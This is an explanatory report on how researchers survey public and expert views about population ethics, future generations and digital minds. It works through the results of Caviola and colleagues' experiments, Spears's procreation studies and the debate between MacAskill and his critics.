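# What the public and experts believe about future generations, population ethics and digital minds

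## The questions, the rival answers and what counts as disagreement

Population ethics is the study of how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people, or different people, exist. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the field its modern form in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and for a long time mainly philosophers and a few economists studied it. Researchers have since surveyed both the public and specialists on its questions and on related ones about distant generations, animals and machines.

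This work addresses five questions. Is it good to bring happy people into existence, or only good that the people who exist are happy? What do people alive now owe those who will live thousands of years from now? Should a benefit count for less because it comes later? How much do animals matter? Could an AI system matter morally for its own sake?

Some everyday choices already depend on the answers. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves mentions whether to have another child, whether to fund condoms in poor countries, and how much to do about climate change if it would lower the number of people the Earth can sustain. Each choice affects both who will exist and how well they will live.

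### Ranking populations of different sizes

In several experiments, *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) gave participants a welfare scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (a state that feels neither good nor bad) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable). Philosophers usually use "welfare" more broadly to mean how good a whole life is for the person living it. They generally put zero at the point where a life becomes worth living, but the arithmetic is the same with either definition.

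In a hypothetical comparison, World A has 1 billion people, each at +90, and World B has 10 billion people, each at +10. Nothing else differs, and neither world is short of food or space.

Totalism is the view that a population is better the larger its total welfare. A's total is 90 billion units and B's is 100 billion, so B is better according to totalism. Averagism is the view that a population is better the higher its average welfare, which makes A better by a wide margin. Totalists don't always prefer the bigger population, however. If B had 8 billion people instead of 10 billion, its total would drop to 80 billion and totalists would prefer A.

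The best-known objection to totalism extends this example. If everyone in B is lowered to +1, a life barely worth living, 91 billion such people still have more total wellbeing than A. Totalism implies that, for any population, however happy, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Averagism avoids this but has an implication that is arguably worse. Adding 1 billion people at +10 to world A lowers the average to 50, while adding 100 million people at −100 lowers it only to about 73. Averagism therefore implies that it is better to add the people in the worst suffering imaginable, even though the others would all have lives worth living. Philosophers call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and Greaves thinks averagism's problems are at least as serious as the one it avoids.

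Other theories change how the sum is calculated. A critical-level theory subtracts a fixed amount from each life before adding up. With that amount set at 5, A is worth 85 billion and B 50 billion, and any amount above about 1.1 puts A ahead. But at 5, the theory also implies that adding a person at +3, whose life is worth living, makes the world worse. Variable-value theories let each extra life count for less as the population grows, and some of them behave like totalism for small populations and like averagism for large ones. These theories matter for interpreting surveys, because a respondent whose answers track both the sum and the average may be confused or may hold a view that philosophers have worked out in print.

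On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, so the comparison between A and B depends on who lives in them. Suppose that existing can be neither better nor worse for a person than never existing. If the two worlds share no inhabitants, neither world is worse for anyone, and neither is better. If A's billion people also live in B, at +10, alongside 9 billion others, B is much worse for that billion and better for no one, so A is better. A questionnaire that does not specify whether the same people live in both worlds therefore gives respondents with person-affecting views too little information to compare them.

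The intuition of neutrality comes from the same two assumptions. It is the view that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for it was "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

"Neither better nor worse" cannot mean "equally good". Greaves sets out John Broome's argument for this. If a world without some person is as good as the same world with that person at a wellbeing level of +5, and also as good as the same world with that person at +100, then the last two worlds must be equally good, and they plainly are not. Defenders of neutrality can reply that worlds with different inhabitants are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If this holds for all such worlds, it has the awkward result that a future in which one set of people lives in bliss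 is no better than a future in which another set lives in hell. An answer scale whose midpoint reads "equally good" also gives no option to someone who thinks the two worlds are incomparable.

Neutrality is also harder to believe about miserable lives. The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have a reason not to create a life if it would be miserable, but no reason to create one just because it would be happy.

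Several philosophers and economists have proved, for various lists of attractive intuitions, that no theory can keep them all. Greaves concludes that picking a theory seems to be "a choice of which intuition one is least unwilling to give up". So specialists who know all the arguments and reason without error can still disagree. They can also agree for different reasons. In 2021, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues jointly declared in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* that a theory can be adequate even if it entails that conclusion. They openly disagreed about why. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, while others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear meaning.

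### Better outcomes and duties

Totalism and averagism are views about which outcomes are better. Philosophers call such judgments axiological and distinguish them from judgments about what anyone must do. Caviola and colleagues give the example of the runaway trolley, where people may think one death is a better outcome than several and still refuse to push a man off a footbridge to save the others. Similarly, a totalist can think that another happy child would make the world better but deny that any couple has a duty to have one. Totalism may imply a moral reason to have the child, but according to Greaves, other reasons may easily override it.

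The procreation asymmetry can be a claim about acts or a claim about value. Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025), in *The Parent Trap*, state it as the claim that creating a miserable person is wrong, other things being equal, and failing to create a happy one is permissible. Caviola and colleagues state it as the claim that adding happy lives is neutral and adding unhappy ones is bad. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, as a totalist who recognises no duty to procreate does. So a poll in which nearly everyone said that couples are free to stay childless would be no evidence about whether they think happy children are good for the world.

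### The far future

Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, describe longtermism roughly as the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They have in mind effects thousands or even millions of years away, whereas familiar appeals for long-term thinking extend only decades or perhaps a century ahead. Strong longtermism has an axiological version, about how good our options are, and a deontic version, about what we should do.

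One premise of the argument concerns the number of future people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for strong longtermism supposes a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives per century, which already gives an expected 100 trillion future people. The other premise is the moral claim, made by Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, that how much something matters does not depend on when it happens. Anyone with a pure time preference, which counts future welfare for less merely because it comes later, rejects this claim. Such a preference can form part of the social discount rate, the yearly rate at which economists reduce future costs and benefits when comparing them with present ones. A person-affecting thinker can accept both premises and still resist the conclusion by replying that if those 100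 trillion people never exist, it is bad for none of them.

The answers could decide how our descendants use resources on an enormous scale. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that computers powered by the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, could run about 10³⁸ simulated human lives per century. If only biological humans count, the figure is about 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom argues that, for a totalist who accepts such numbers, cutting the risk of losing this future by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. On a person-affecting view, it is no loss if those people never come to exist, and speed matters as well as safety, because people alive now gain only if they survive long enough to share in the results. An averagist would presumably want fewer and happier inhabitants. The value of such a future also depends heavily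 on whether simulated people would feel anything. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* argues that digital minds could far exceed humans in number and in other quantities that matter morally, so giving their interests too much or too little weight could do great harm.

### Who counts, and why

Whether animals and machines count depends on whether they have moral status, which means mattering morally for one's own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering we have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, whatever the consequences for anyone else. For utilitarians, a being with moral status is one whose interests count in calculating the best outcome. Others hold that we owe such a being certain treatment and wrong it if we fall short. Some of them allow degrees of status, with ordinary adult humans at the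 top.

People's choices about whom to rescue may not reveal their views on moral status. Someone who would save a human before a rabbit may still think the two have equal status. Peter Singer and Jeff McMahan have both argued that death is very bad for an ordinary human adult but not for most animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this difference alone could explain the choice. McMahan does think the human has higher status, but for other reasons.

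With machines, we must first ask whether they are conscious, which is a question of fact. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) defines a conscious system as one with subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) use "sentience" more narrowly, to require experiences that feel good or bad. Strictly speaking, a digital mind is a computer system with subjective experience. But *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) counts systems by observable traits and leaves open whether they have any experience, so a forecast that uses the term this way may include systems that have none.

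### Disagreement about facts and about values

Two people might both say that AI systems deserve no protection. The first thinks that only living things can feel, but would want to protect a machine if it could feel. The second thinks that machines may well come to feel, but that only humans matter morally. A survey would record them as agreeing. A third person might share all the first person's values but think that the right computation is enough for feeling. The survey would record a moral disagreement between the first and the third, although they disagree only about a factual question.

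Experts disagree about whether AI systems could be conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes a split between biological naturalists, who regard consciousness as a biological phenomenon, and computational functionalists, who hold that it does not depend on what a system is made of. More data will not easily settle this, because each theory of consciousness identifies different signs of it, and nobody has shown that those signs mean the same thing in a machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that the dispute is mainly about the level of description at which consciousness arises, and proposes using the evidence to assign probabilities to the rival theories.

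People would still disagree about values even if they agreed on whether machines can feel. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could be a person without being able to feel anything. They use the political philosopher John Rawls's standard, which defines a person as a being with the capacity for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and argue that neither capacity requires sentience. They do not think that current systems have either capacity. Conclusive proof that machines feel nothing would rule out moral status for someone who ties it to feeling, but it would not refute Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's argument.

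Answers to questions about the far future also mix facts and values. A respondent may refuse to pay for a benefit a thousand years away because they do not care about the people who would receive it, or because they doubt the money would reach those people.

### Averages and spread

Reports of disagreement often compare the averages of two groups, which can hide disagreement within a group. Suppose everyone in one group answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, while half of the other group answers 1 and half answers 7. Both groups average 4, even though the second is split between the two ends of the scale.

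The opposite error, treating a small gap between averages as a divide between groups, is probably easier to make. Two groups of a thousand people might average 4.4 and 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in each, which is a fairly wide scatter on such a scale. The gap would pass any usual test of statistical significance. But if the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group would outscore a random member of the lower one only about 57 times in 100, so you could infer little about someone's opinion from their group. Disagreement between economists and philosophers is a separate finding from disagreement among economists, and readers need the whole distribution of answers to tell which one a study supports.

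### Establishing that people disagree

Survey researchers first need to choose questions that cover one thing at a time, separating which outcome is better from what people have a duty to do, and facts from values. The choice of respondents matters just as much. "Experts" on AI consciousness might mean philosophers of mind, neuroscientists or machine-learning engineers, and there is no reason to expect these groups to give the same answers.

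An answer is useful only if the respondent has considered the case the researcher intended. In their population-size experiments, Caviola and colleagues told participants to assume that resources were plentiful and that several Earth-like planets were available, because participants might otherwise have rejected the larger population only to avoid overcrowding. They excluded from the main analysis participants who rejected these assumptions and, in one experiment, those who could not say how a person at level 0 would feel. Such precautions make the answers easier to interpret, but excluding participants also makes the sample a little less representative of the public.

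Answers can also change with the wording of a question even when its substance stays the same, which is called a framing effect. Researchers usually test for this by giving different versions of the question to randomly chosen halves of the sample. If the halves differ about as much as two countries or two professions do, the apparent disagreement between those groups may come from the questionnaire. It makes sense to compare groups only after this check, using identical questions and reporting the spread alongside the average.

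Researchers also need to test whether people's answers hold up when they think harder. Caviola and colleagues asked some participants to go with their first gut reaction and others to think long and hard before answering. This is a mild test, since nobody has to face an opponent's best argument. In stronger tests, researchers present that argument and ask again, sometimes after a delay. A difference that then disappears was partly due to inattention. One that persists among people who understand both sides is more likely to be a deep disagreement, which leaves less reason to hope that everyone would eventually converge without having to compromise.

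## Measuring whether people think it good to create happy lives

Researchers have asked Americans whether it is good to create happy lives in two main ways. Some questions describe a world containing both happy and unhappy people and ask how many must be happy for its existence to be a good thing. People usually want the happy to outnumber the unhappy by a clear margin, which suggests that they give suffering more weight. Other questions ask whether a world gets better or worse when one more person joins it. Here, people rate adding a happy person about as good as adding an unhappy person is bad. Caviola and colleagues found both of these patterns when they asked both kinds of question.

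### How many people must be happy

In Study 1a, about half of the 474 participants imagined a world of 1,000 people. Some were always extremely happy, with experiences like falling in love, and the others were always extremely unhappy, with experiences like being tortured. These participants gave the percentage of happy people that would make it better for this world to exist than not. The average answer was about 76%, or roughly three happy people for every unhappy one. The remaining participants imagined a world where everyone was happy part of the time and unhappy the rest. They said people would need to be happy 75% of the time for this world to be better than no world.

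This could mean only that people think torture is more intense than falling in love. A classical utilitarian, who gives equal weight to equal amounts of happiness and suffering, would also answer 75% if they thought torture was three times as intense. Study 1b, with 356 participants, therefore used the scale from −100 to +100, with mild happiness at +1 and mild unhappiness at −1. Each participant considered one of four combinations. Study 1c, with 278 participants, explicitly stated that the happiness and suffering were equally intense.

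The table below converts the averages into ratios. The last column gives the ratio at which total welfare on the scale is zero, which is the threshold a classical utilitarian would use.

| World | Average share of happiness required | Happy to unhappy | Ratio at which the sum is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love and torture, share of people (1a) | 75.6% | 3.1 to 1 | no scale given |
| Love and torture, share of time (1a) | 75.0% | 3.0 to 1 | no scale given |
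| Extreme happiness, extreme suffering (1b) | 72.0% | 2.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mild happiness, extreme suffering (1b) | 82.0% | 4.5 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| Extreme happiness, mild suffering (1b) | 61.9% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Mild happiness, mild suffering (1b) | 64.6% | 1.8 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mild and equally intense, share of people (1c) | 61.8% | 1.6 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Mild and equally intense, share of time (1c) | 60.4% | 1.5 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

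These ratios can mislead because they are calculated from average answers. If one participant answers 50% (1 to 1) and another answers 90% (9 to 1), their average is 70%, or 2.3 to 1.

In Study 1b, the answers moved in the expected direction as the intensities changed, but very little. When happiness was mild and suffering extreme, the average participant began to call the world good with 820 people at +1 and 180 at −100, a total welfare of −17,180. When happiness was extreme and suffering mild, the threshold was 620 people at +100 and 380 at −1, a total of +61,620. Nobody adding up the numbers on the scale would give both answers. It seems more likely that many participants felt a good world needs a comfortable majority of happy people, and then adjusted that majority a little for intensity. If so, we can't read "three to one" as the weight people put on a unit of suffering.

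Study 1c is the cleanest test of whether people weigh happiness and suffering equally. Participants read that an hour of the good experiences followed by an hour of the bad ones would strike anyone in this world as exactly neutral overall. They still asked for about 60% happiness on average, and Caviola and colleagues conclude that people count suffering as somewhat worse than equally intense happiness is good. But the most common answer was 51%, the answer a classical utilitarian should give. About 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with about 20% in Study 1b, where participants considered mild happiness and mild suffering. So a large minority weighed the two equally when told that the intensities were the same, and the average combines their answers with those of people who wanted much more happiness.

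The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two experts evaluate these experiments. According to Reinstein's summary, one objected to reporting such averages as what "people believe", because the average of several moral positions may be one that nobody holds.

### Adding one person

In Study 2a, 157 participants imagined a world of one million people, all at 0 on the scale. They separately rated how much better or worse the world would become if one person at +100 or one person at −100 joined it, from 1 ("much worse") through 4 ("equally good") to 7 ("much better"). Ratings averaged 5.06 for adding the happy person and 3.08 for adding the unhappy person. The first average is 1.06 points above the midpoint and the second is 0.92 below it, and the difference between those distances is small enough to be chance. Caviola and colleagues had predicted that the unhappy person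 would move ratings further from the midpoint.

They ran the experiment again with 369 new participants, each of whom rated only a happy or only an unhappy addition. In this version, Study 2b, the world was either empty or already held 10 billion people at 0.

| World before the addition | Happy person added | Unhappy person added |
|---|---|---|
| One million people (2a) | 5.06 | 3.08 |
| Empty (2b) | 5.64 | 2.38 |
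| 10 billion people (2b) | 4.74 | 3.14 |

The ratings were again close to symmetrical and were stronger in the empty world. Fewer than 2% of participants answered that the question made no sense to them or that they didn't know.

A person who accepts the intuition of neutrality should rate adding a happy person a 4. The average ratings are clearly higher, so participants as a group did not accept the intuition, though a large minority may have. Participants in Study 2a gave 4.23 to adding a person at exactly 0, so a small part of the preference for adding happy people may be a preference for adding people of any kind. The ratings remained symmetrical when the researchers controlled for this.

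Critics of such questions often suspect that people approve of creating a happy child because it would bring joy to its parents and friends. The empty world also helps test this, because it contains nobody else who could benefit. Participants liked adding a happy person most in that world.

### Why the two methods disagree

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a final state differently from a change. On this account, people expect a whole population's overall balance of happiness and unhappiness to meet a minimum standard, but judge an addition only by whether it is an improvement. The researchers think people can consistently see a happy addition as being as good as an unhappy one is bad, while still requiring the population as a whole to have clearly more happiness than unhappiness.

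That is true only for someone who denies that a world's value is the sum of the changes that produced it. Suppose we add 55 happy people and 45 equally unhappy people, one by one, to an empty world. If each unhappy person offsets one happy person, the ten remaining happy people should make the result better than the empty world, but the average answer in Study 1c implies that it would be worse.

Another possible explanation is that "much worse" means something more drastic to people than "much better", so someone who rates a happy person 5 and an unhappy person 3 need not think that the two cancel out. Participants in Study 2a and Study 2b were never asked about adding one happy and one unhappy person together, which would have tested this directly. The whole-world questions do require people to trade happiness against suffering, so despite their other faults they are the better guide to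 how much weight people give each.

The other Unjournal reviewer, the economist and ethicist Stijn Bruers, thinks the asymmetry in the whole-world answers may come from the question. In *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, Bruers (2025) calls the two sets of results apparently contradictory and complains that Caviola and colleagues did not address one possible explanation. They asked what it would take for a world to be "overall positive" but not what it would take for it to be "overall negative". Someone who feels unable to call a world good or bad when between 40% and 60% of its people are happy would require 60% happiness to call it positive and 60% unhappiness to call it negative. These thresholds are symmetrical, but a researcher who asked only about the first would record a bias against suffering. Running both versions would be inexpensive, and until someone does so, the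 60% figure from Study 1c is weak evidence of a real asymmetry in values.

Both methods give evidence against the strict asymmetry, on which happy lives add nothing. On that view, even a world of entirely happy people is no better than an empty one, and a single miserable inhabitant makes it worse. Someone who held it could not say that a world becomes good at 75% happiness, or at any other percentage. A few of the people who gave the highest answers in Study 1a could hold this view, but the averages count against it, as do the ratings for single additions.

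All these participants were Americans recruited online, and the researchers did not register their plans for Study 2a or 2b in advance. Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject neutrality and the asymmetry, and expects their answers to depend on which other options are available. Reinstein, who wrote up the evaluations, looked for follow-up studies and found none.

### A couple deciding whether to have a third child

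The economist Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked a more familiar kind of question, about moral reasons for having a child. His experiments began in autumn 2014. Participants read about a couple with two children and a happy family who are considering conceiving another child. They then saw seven possible facts in random order, such as that the couple will inherit a fortune or that the child would be good at sports. The two facts of interest were that the child's life would be especially happy and well worth living, and that it would be especially unhappy and not worth living. For each fact, participants said whether it was an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or ethically irrelevant. The instructions stressed that a reason need not be decisive.

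Study 1a had 232 usable participants. In Study 1b, another 186 answered on a nine-point scale. Spears excluded the roughly 10% who gave perverse answers, such as saying that a good life was a reason not to have the child.

| Answer | Three options | Nine-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Both happiness and unhappiness matter | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only unhappiness matters (the asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
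| Only happiness matters | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither matters | 8.6% | 7.0% |

So almost three-quarters rejected the asymmetry, and not significantly more people supported it than thought the child's happiness and unhappiness were both irrelevant.

In the three-option version, about 17% of women supported the asymmetry, compared with 7% of men. Spears suggests that men may underestimate the costs of bearing and raising children. Participants who considered the unhappy life first were more likely to say that both facts mattered (80%, compared with 68% of those who considered the happy life first). This effect appeared mainly among people who did badly on a short test of maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Spears infers that some people find the asymmetry attractive at first but give it up once they compare the two cases.

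A second experiment gives a much less lopsided result. Each participant considered only one possible child, whose life would be on a given rung of a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). Each extra rung raised the share who saw a reason for having the child by five or six percentage points, so a wonderful life counted for more than a good one, which a believer in the strict asymmetry should deny. But bad lives still had more influence, since Spears's fitted lines imply that about 75% counted a life at 0 as a reason against having the child, while about 53% counted a life at 10 as a reason in favour.

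The philosopher Aaron (2022) emphasizes this in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*. He estimates from Spears's graphs that roughly 47% of participants at the top rung counted a happy life as relevant, far below the figure of about 78% in the earlier version. Probably only 20 to 40 people saw each rung, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the drop is too big to ignore. Two changes in the design could explain it. Participants no longer had a miserable child to compare with the happy one, and the "irrelevant" option now added that the fact might still matter to the couple for reasons unrelated to morality, which made it easier to choose.

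Aaron's main objection is that even participants who ticked "reason in favour" may not have meant that a child's happiness is in itself a reason to create it. They may have been thinking of the joy a happy child brings to its parents and siblings. Or they may have thought that knowing the child will be happy would reassure a couple who were hesitating because of worries about, say, a serious illness, even if happiness in itself gave the couple no reason to have a child. They may also have thought that the good things in a life can make up for the bad things without being a reason to create it, much as a shock absorber softens a bump without moving the car forward. Participants who held any of these views had no suitable box to tick. Religious reasons for having children could also have led people to tick "reason in favour".

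Spears had already tested part of this in a third experiment with 264 participants. Half read that everyone except the new child would be equally well off either way, and this made no difference to the answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know this, and that the test used the ladder version, where support was lower to begin with. His first worry seems less serious than the others, given how participants in Caviola and colleagues' Study 2b responded to an empty world. The worry about making up for bad things is harder to dismiss, and settling it would take a new questionnaire.

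In *Reply to Aaron*, Spears (2022) concedes that the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible "is almost certainly not a number in my paper". But he asks whether something that takes so much philosophical care to isolate can be a pre-theoretical intuition. He says support for the asymmetry is partial and depends on circumstances, whether the share is a quarter, a half or three-quarters.

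### Whether the asymmetry is common sense

Philosophers have often assumed otherwise. Narveson first discussed the asymmetry in 1967, and Jeff McMahan, who named it in 1981, wrote that common sense approves of it. In 2009 McMahan still found it intuitively compelling, though extraordinarily difficult to justify. Frick wrote in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) that it strikes many people as highly plausible, including some who have argued against it in print. But Richard Chappell argued in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2017) that it appeals only at first sight and that common sense, on reflection, contains no such principle.

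This disagreement matters because some of the asymmetry's defenders offer little support for it beyond intuition. Aaron observes that several of them assume the asymmetry because it is intuitive, then look for a consistent theory that fits it. Campbell and Kaczmarek argue that one family of these theories fails to imply the asymmetry. If most people never had the intuition, there is less reason to keep looking for a theory that does.

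However, the philosophers and the survey participants were partly answering different questions. Earl (2017), in *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry*, starts from the claim that most of us think it is wrong to create a miserable child but not wrong to fail to create a happy one. These surveys don't contradict that claim, because neither Spears nor Caviola and colleagues asked participants what would be wrong.

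McMahan originally said that a happy life provides no moral reason to create it "or only a relatively weak" one, and Spears notes that his own ladder results may fit this weaker version. Frick mainly defends the strict version, on which there is no reason at all, and also holds that adding happy lives does not make the world better. Most of Spears's participants rejected the claim about reasons when they considered both lives together, and on average Caviola and colleagues' participants rejected the claim about value. If only 15% of the public agreed with Frick, he could still be right that "many people" do, but the strict asymmetry would not be common sense.

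Frick also appeals to how people act, citing an example from the philosopher John Broome. When officials decide how much to spend on safer roads, they count the people whose lives they would save. They ignore those people's descendants, although the descendants' combined welfare would be far larger. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone's answer to a strange question. But officials ignore miserable descendants as well as happy ones, so the practice fits a general indifference to population size better than it fits the asymmetry. They may also leave out such distant effects simply from habit.

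### What MacAskill and his critics make of the results

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a popular book on longtermism, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that it is good to create happy people. He thinks that any argument that creating a life of suffering is bad would also be a good argument that creating a flourishing one is good. In support, he cites the symmetrical ratings that Caviola and colleagues found for adding one person.

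Vinding (2022), in *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, accepts this as a summary of one question but objects that it leaves out most of the study. Participants wanted three happy people for each unhappy one, and a surplus of happiness even when happiness and unhappiness were equally intense. They cared more about keeping unhappy populations small than about making happy ones large. In a pilot about pushing a button to create a new world, answers were far more lopsided. Vinding concludes that people generally do endorse significant asymmetries.

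Vinding also rejects MacAskill's argument itself. He argues that suffering is bad for the person who suffers, but someone who never exists is not deprived of pleasure. This is a reason against creating miserable lives, but it gives no support to creating happy ones. MacAskill asks readers to picture happy children growing up to lead rewarding lives and to consider whether their existence makes the world better. Vinding points out that these children already exist, so readers may be approving of their lives continuing rather than of their being created.

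The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* uses the same data to argue that if governments represented their citizens' average views about the long-term future, they would put preventing vast miserable populations ahead of creating vast happy ones. It also cites two other surveys. In one, run by the Future of Life Institute with 14,866 respondents, "minimizing suffering" was the most popular aim for a future civilisation, though only about a third ranked it first. In the other, about 45% of 99 respondents said that no number of extra happy years would persuade them to endure one minute of extreme suffering, but this sample is tiny and the question concerns a tradeoff within one person's own life.

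MacAskill and Vinding disagree partly because they use the word "asymmetry" for different views. MacAskill rejects the view that happy lives add no value, and the surveys mostly support him. Vinding defends the view that suffering weighs more than happiness, and the whole-world averages support him, subject to Bruers's doubt about the wording. Both can be right, because someone who requires three happy people for every unhappy one still thinks that happy lives add value. Otherwise, no number of them would be enough.

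Much of MacAskill's case would also hold under a three-to-one standard. A future with nine happy people for each miserable one would easily meet it, so the extra weight on suffering would change the conclusion only if the future turned out much worse than that. Vinding suggests, more radically, that no amount of happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. The average participant in Study 1a disagreed, and was willing to call a world good even if almost a quarter of its people lived with something like constant torture.

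## Measuring how people trade population size against average welfare

Adding a very happy person to a world where everyone else is at 0 raises both total and average welfare, so people's approval of such additions can't show which of the two they care about. Researchers need comparisons on which totalism and averagism disagree, and these are easy to get wrong. In a 2015 experiment by Starmans and Bloom, the vast majority of participants preferred one person at level 5 of a happiness scale to 15 people at level 1. The scale described level 1 as "very sad", so, as Caviola and colleagues note, participants may have thought those 15 lives were bad. In that case a totalist would share their preference, so the result may not reflect averagism.

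Researchers can separate concern for total welfare from concern for average welfare by holding one fixed and varying the other. If two happy populations have the same average welfare but different sizes, a totalist prefers the larger one and an averagist is indifferent. If they have the same total but different averages, an averagist prefers the one with the higher average and a totalist is indifferent. Researchers can then ask people to choose between a higher total and a higher average, to see how much of one they will give up for the other.

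### The same average, different sizes

Participants in *Making people happy or making happy people?* (Spears, 2017) first chose between smaller populations with higher average incomes and larger ones with lower average incomes. Increasing a population's size made participants more likely to choose it, on average. But the choices were about income, and participants may have had very different ideas of how happy people would be at each income.

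Another of his studies addressed the philosophical question more directly by asking participants to rank six populations, made up of either "10 billion" or "many more" people with bad, good or excellent lives. Caviola and colleagues report that 46% thought more excellent lives were better than fewer, but only 35% thought so about good lives, and 69% preferred fewer bad lives to more. Only 12% were indifferent between a smaller and a larger population with the same level of welfare, as a strict averagist would be.

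So fewer than half gave the totalist answer about happy lives, but some participants mentioned overpopulation in their comments, and a world with "many more" than 10 billion people could raise that worry. Caviola and colleagues tried to rule this concern out in Study 3a. Their 789 participants read about pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, with several Earth-like planets and no shortage of resources. The larger civilisation always had ten times as many people as the smaller, and everyone in both civilisations was equally happy or equally unhappy. Participants rated which civilisation they would prefer to come into existence, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). Afterwards, they all answered the same questions about people whose lives were exactly neutral.

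| Inhabitants | 1,000 or 10,000 | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants clearly preferred 10,000 happy people over 1,000, but they slightly preferred 1 billion over 10 billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people became stronger as the numbers grew. The Center for Reducing Suffering bases part of its case on this pattern.

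The ratings for neutral lives suggest a less dramatic reading. They fell by more than a point as the populations grew, even though nobody in them was happy or unhappy, so participants seem to have disliked very large populations in general. Subtracting the neutral rating from the other two roughly corrects for this. After the correction, the preference for more happy people shrinks from 0.47 to 0.23 points as the populations grow, but never reverses. The preference for fewer unhappy people shrinks from 1.61 to 1.16 points. It is still several times stronger than the preference for more happy people, which supports the claim that people care more about the number of unhappy lives. But there is little sign that they care about it more as the numbers grow.

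Participants also disagreed widely. The answers about billions of happy people had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so many people must have been on each side of the midpoint. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million. For an unhappy civilisation it was 100, and the researchers could not explain why it wasn't zero. They suggest that some participants may have wanted humanity to continue for reasons unrelated to welfare.

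### The same total, different averages

In Study 3b, 825 participants chose between pairs such as 4,000 people at a welfare level of +60 and 6,000 people at +40. Both populations have a total welfare of 240,000, so a totalist should be indifferent and answer 4. The average answer was 2.28, clearly favouring the smaller, happier population. Participants who considered unhappy people were just as averagist, and preferred 6,000 people at −40 to 4,000 at −60. Changing the thousands to millions or billions made almost no difference. Fewer than half of the participants recognised that the totals were equal, but those who did showed the same pattern.

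This is weaker evidence for averagism than it seems. Someone who thinks one life at +60 is worth two lives at +40, instead of one and a half, would judge that the smaller population has more total welfare. In the unhappy case, someone who thinks intense suffering is disproportionately bad would choose the larger population for the same reason. These participants would be totalists who disagree with how the scale spaces levels of welfare.

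### A thousand blissful people or a hundred thousand happy ones

That explanation is much less plausible for Study 3c, where the civilisations differed far more in size. One always had 1,000 people at +100, and the other had at least 100 times as many people at a lower level. For example, a civilisation of 100,000 people at +50 has 50 times the total welfare of the smaller one (5 million against 100,000) but half the average. A totalist should firmly choose the larger civilisation and an averagist the smaller.

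The 461 participants considered five such dilemmas, about either happy or unhappy people. Caviola and colleagues told half of them to follow their first gut reaction and half to think long and hard. In the table, 1 is the averagist answer, 4 means that the two populations are equally good, and 7 is the totalist answer. For unhappy people, the welfare levels are negative and the totalist prefers the smaller population.

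| Alternative to 1,000 people at ±100 | Happy, gut | Happy, reflection | Unhappy, gut | Unhappy, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at ±90 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.34 | 4.76 |
| 100,000 at ±70 | 3.51 | 4.21 | 3.55 | 4.06 |
| 100,000 at ±50 | 2.71 | 3.28 | 3.12 | 3.19 |
| 1 million at ±50 | 2.87 | 3.49 | 3.44 | 3.77 |
| 1 billion at ±50 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.80 | 4.22 |

Some participants must have been balancing population size against average welfare. The same participants answered all five questions, and on average they favoured the larger happy population when its members were at +90 and the smaller one when they were at +50. A mixture of strict totalists and strict averagists could produce an average near the midpoint, but it could not explain this change, because neither group would switch between the larger and smaller population from one question to another.

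When the larger happy population was at +50, its size hardly affected answers. Increasing it from 100,000 people to 1 billion made its total welfare 10,000 times greater but moved answers by less than 0.3 points. A totalist would choose the 1,000 people at +100 over the billion at +50 only if they believed that one life at +100 was worth more than a million lives at +50, when on the scale it is worth only two. Caviola and colleagues suggest instead that people expect a population to reach some minimum average, above +50, and don't think any increase in size can make up for falling short.

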